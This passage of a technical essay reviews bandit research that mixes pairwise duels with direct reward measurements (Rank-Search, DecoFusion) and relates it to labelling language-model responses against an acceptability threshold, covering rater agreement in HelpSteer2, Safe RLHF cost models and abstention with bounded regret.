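Labels usually cost more than comparisons, so it helps to know how few are enough. In *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) study a learner that has to find every option whose average reward is above a fixed threshold. It can compare two options (a duel) or measure one directly (a pull). Some pulls are always necessary, because duels alone can at best rank the options.

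Their algorithm, Rank-Search, works in rounds:

1. It compares each unresolved option with random opponents and ranks the options by their win rates.
2. It measures the middle option directly until it is confident which side of the threshold the option is on.
3. It moves to the better or worse half of the ranking accordingly and repeats the test, until it has located the boundary.
4. It labels every option that is clearly above or below the boundary and starts a new round, with more precise comparisons, for the rest.

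With 1,000 options, each search measures only about ten of them. In Xu and colleagues' favourable examples, where few options are close to the threshold, the number of direct measurements for $K$ options grows with the square of $\log K$. A method without duels needs a number of measurements proportional to $K$. The algorithm assumes only that each acceptable option has a higher win rate against random opponents than each unacceptable one, so it doesn't require a consistent order among the options.

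Searching for the boundary takes far fewer duels than ranking every option first. In one simulation, two standard ranking methods needed hundreds of millions of duels to order just 20 options, because some were nearly tied. Rank-Search doesn't have to work out the order of two options on the same side of the threshold.

Combining comparisons with direct measurements saves less when many options are near the threshold, because the number of measurements needed to classify an option grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold. If a response counts as acceptable when most raters approve of it, one with 55% approval takes 64 times as many ratings to classify as one with 90%. Xu and colleagues tested Rank-Search, which combines the two, on 491 reading passages graded from 1 to 12, where the task was to find those at level 7 or above. It still used fewer direct measurements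 than the methods without comparisons, but its advantage was smaller than in the simulations, probably because many passages were at level 6 or 7.

For a language model, the options would be the responses to one prompt. A developer could directly check ten responses per prompt for a few important questions, but not for millions of ordinary ones. The developer could instead sort responses to many prompts by a reward model's score and check those near the boundary. This works only if the scores are comparable across prompts, which requires cross-prompt comparisons or labels.

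Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study how much regret a learner incurs when it uses both kinds of feedback. In each round, the learner measures one option directly and picks a pair to compare. Its total regret gives weight $\alpha$ to the shortfall of the measured option and weight $1-\alpha$ to the average shortfall of the pair.

Under a common assumption, they prove that the learner has to pay for ruling out each inferior option in only one of the two ways, whichever is cheaper. If $\Delta^R$ is the option's gap in reward and $\Delta^D$ its gap in win probability, the cost is of order

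$$\min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{\Delta^R},\ \frac{1-\alpha}{\Delta^D}\Big\}\log T.$$

With equal weights, a reward gap of 0.1 and a win-probability gap of 0.2, the regret is $5\log T$ from reward feedback and $2.5\log T$ from duels, so the learner should use duels. The DecoFusion algorithm estimates which kind of feedback adds less regret for each option, and its total regret matches the lower limit up to a constant factor.

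The most useful case for showing users two good responses is $\alpha=0$, where direct measurements add nothing to the regret. DecoFusion's regret then stops growing with $T$, which is impossible with duels alone. If a developer can run every script in a test environment, the learner can rule out bad scripts without showing them to anyone.

Regret in this model still measures distance from the best option, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the chosen options are acceptable. But the developer can also use the direct measurements to estimate each option's reward and compare it with a threshold.

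### Whether raters can apply an absolute standard

Christiano preferred comparisons partly because his ratings depended on the alternatives. He also saw a conflict between making ratings sensitive enough to reward small improvements and keeping them consistent enough that the same quality always gets the same number.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* partly tests whether ratings are noisier than comparisons. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.49 for the raw comparisons. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs on which even these differed widely, and to 0.88 after they also removed pairs with no clear winner. The existing helpfulness ratings had a kappa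 of 0.79. The comparisons were somewhat more consistent than the ratings only after heavy filtering, so this is weak evidence that ratings are too noisy to use.

The two kinds of judgment also largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Comparisons picked up finer distinctions, as Christiano would expect. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

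In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' final cost model predicted the safety labels correctly 86% of the time but predicted which response was more harmful only 70% of the time. Part of the difference must come from pairs in which both responses were clearly safe or both were clearly harmful, which are easy to label but hard to rank. Still, a model can evidently learn labels even when comparisons are difficult.

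None of this addresses Christiano's point that ratings depend on what else the rater has seen. The HelpSteer2 annotators could see both responses when they rated each one. A better test would show some raters a response beside a good alternative, and show other raters the same response beside a bad one. If seeing a good alternative raised raters' standard by 0.5, a response that would otherwise score +0.3 would score −0.2 and get a different label.

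Written criteria can limit this drift. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers had 14 categories to check, and a script either returns 0 or doesn't. But the threshold still depends on the criteria. Pandit and colleagues labelled any information that could help someone cause harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, a standard that a novelist or a security researcher might find too strict.

Christiano's objection is stronger against detailed ratings than against a threshold. A rater who only has to say whether a response is acceptable doesn't need to notice small improvements, because comparisons can capture those. Errors will be most common near the threshold, where they usually matter least. For most purposes, a comparison plus a yes-or-no label for each response therefore seems better than either alone.

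### When no response is acceptable

A system that can recognise an unacceptable response doesn't have to show it to the user. It can generate more candidates, or it can abstain by asking for more detail, passing the question to a person or saying that it has no good answer.

Allowing abstention also improves what a regret bound can guarantee. If the learner can choose "no answer", which has the same utility as a response exactly at the threshold (0), the best available choice is never below the threshold. For prompt B, the best choice is then to show nothing, so showing the script worth −1 now falls short of the best choice by 1 instead of 0.

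On any prompt, a response at least 0.5 below the threshold now has a shortfall of at least 0.5. If strong regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200, such a response can appear in at most 400 rounds. Unlike the earlier bound, this one doesn't require a positive margin, so it also covers prompts with no acceptable response. On those prompts, it doesn't limit how often responses only slightly below the threshold appear.

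The bound also rules out a system that avoids mistakes by never answering. If every prompt has a margin of 0.5, a system that always abstains has a regret of at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

AISI asks whether a system can decline to answer unsafe or uncertain questions while its overseer still learns as much as possible and overall regret stays bounded. This is difficult because abstaining removes the hardest cases from training. Suppose the system wrongly concludes that all its answers about medicine doses are unacceptable. It stops showing them, so nobody rates them and the mistake is never corrected.

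The fused-feedback model suggests a partial solution, in which "no answer" is one more option on the list and annotators or automatic tests judge the responses the system withholds. If those judgments have no downside for users, Wang, Zeng and colleagues' result for $\alpha=0$ implies that regret can stay constant while the system keeps learning about answers it doesn't show. But their theorem assumes a fixed list of options with stable rewards, whereas a language model faces new prompts and can write an unlimited number of responses.

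AISI also asks whether an oversight method could itself abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and says it knows of no earlier work on this. One reason to want such a method is that an adversarial question may influence the overseer as well as the system. If it does, sending the withheld answers to that overseer would add false labels, and the learner would need another source of feedback on the questions where mistakes could be most harmful.
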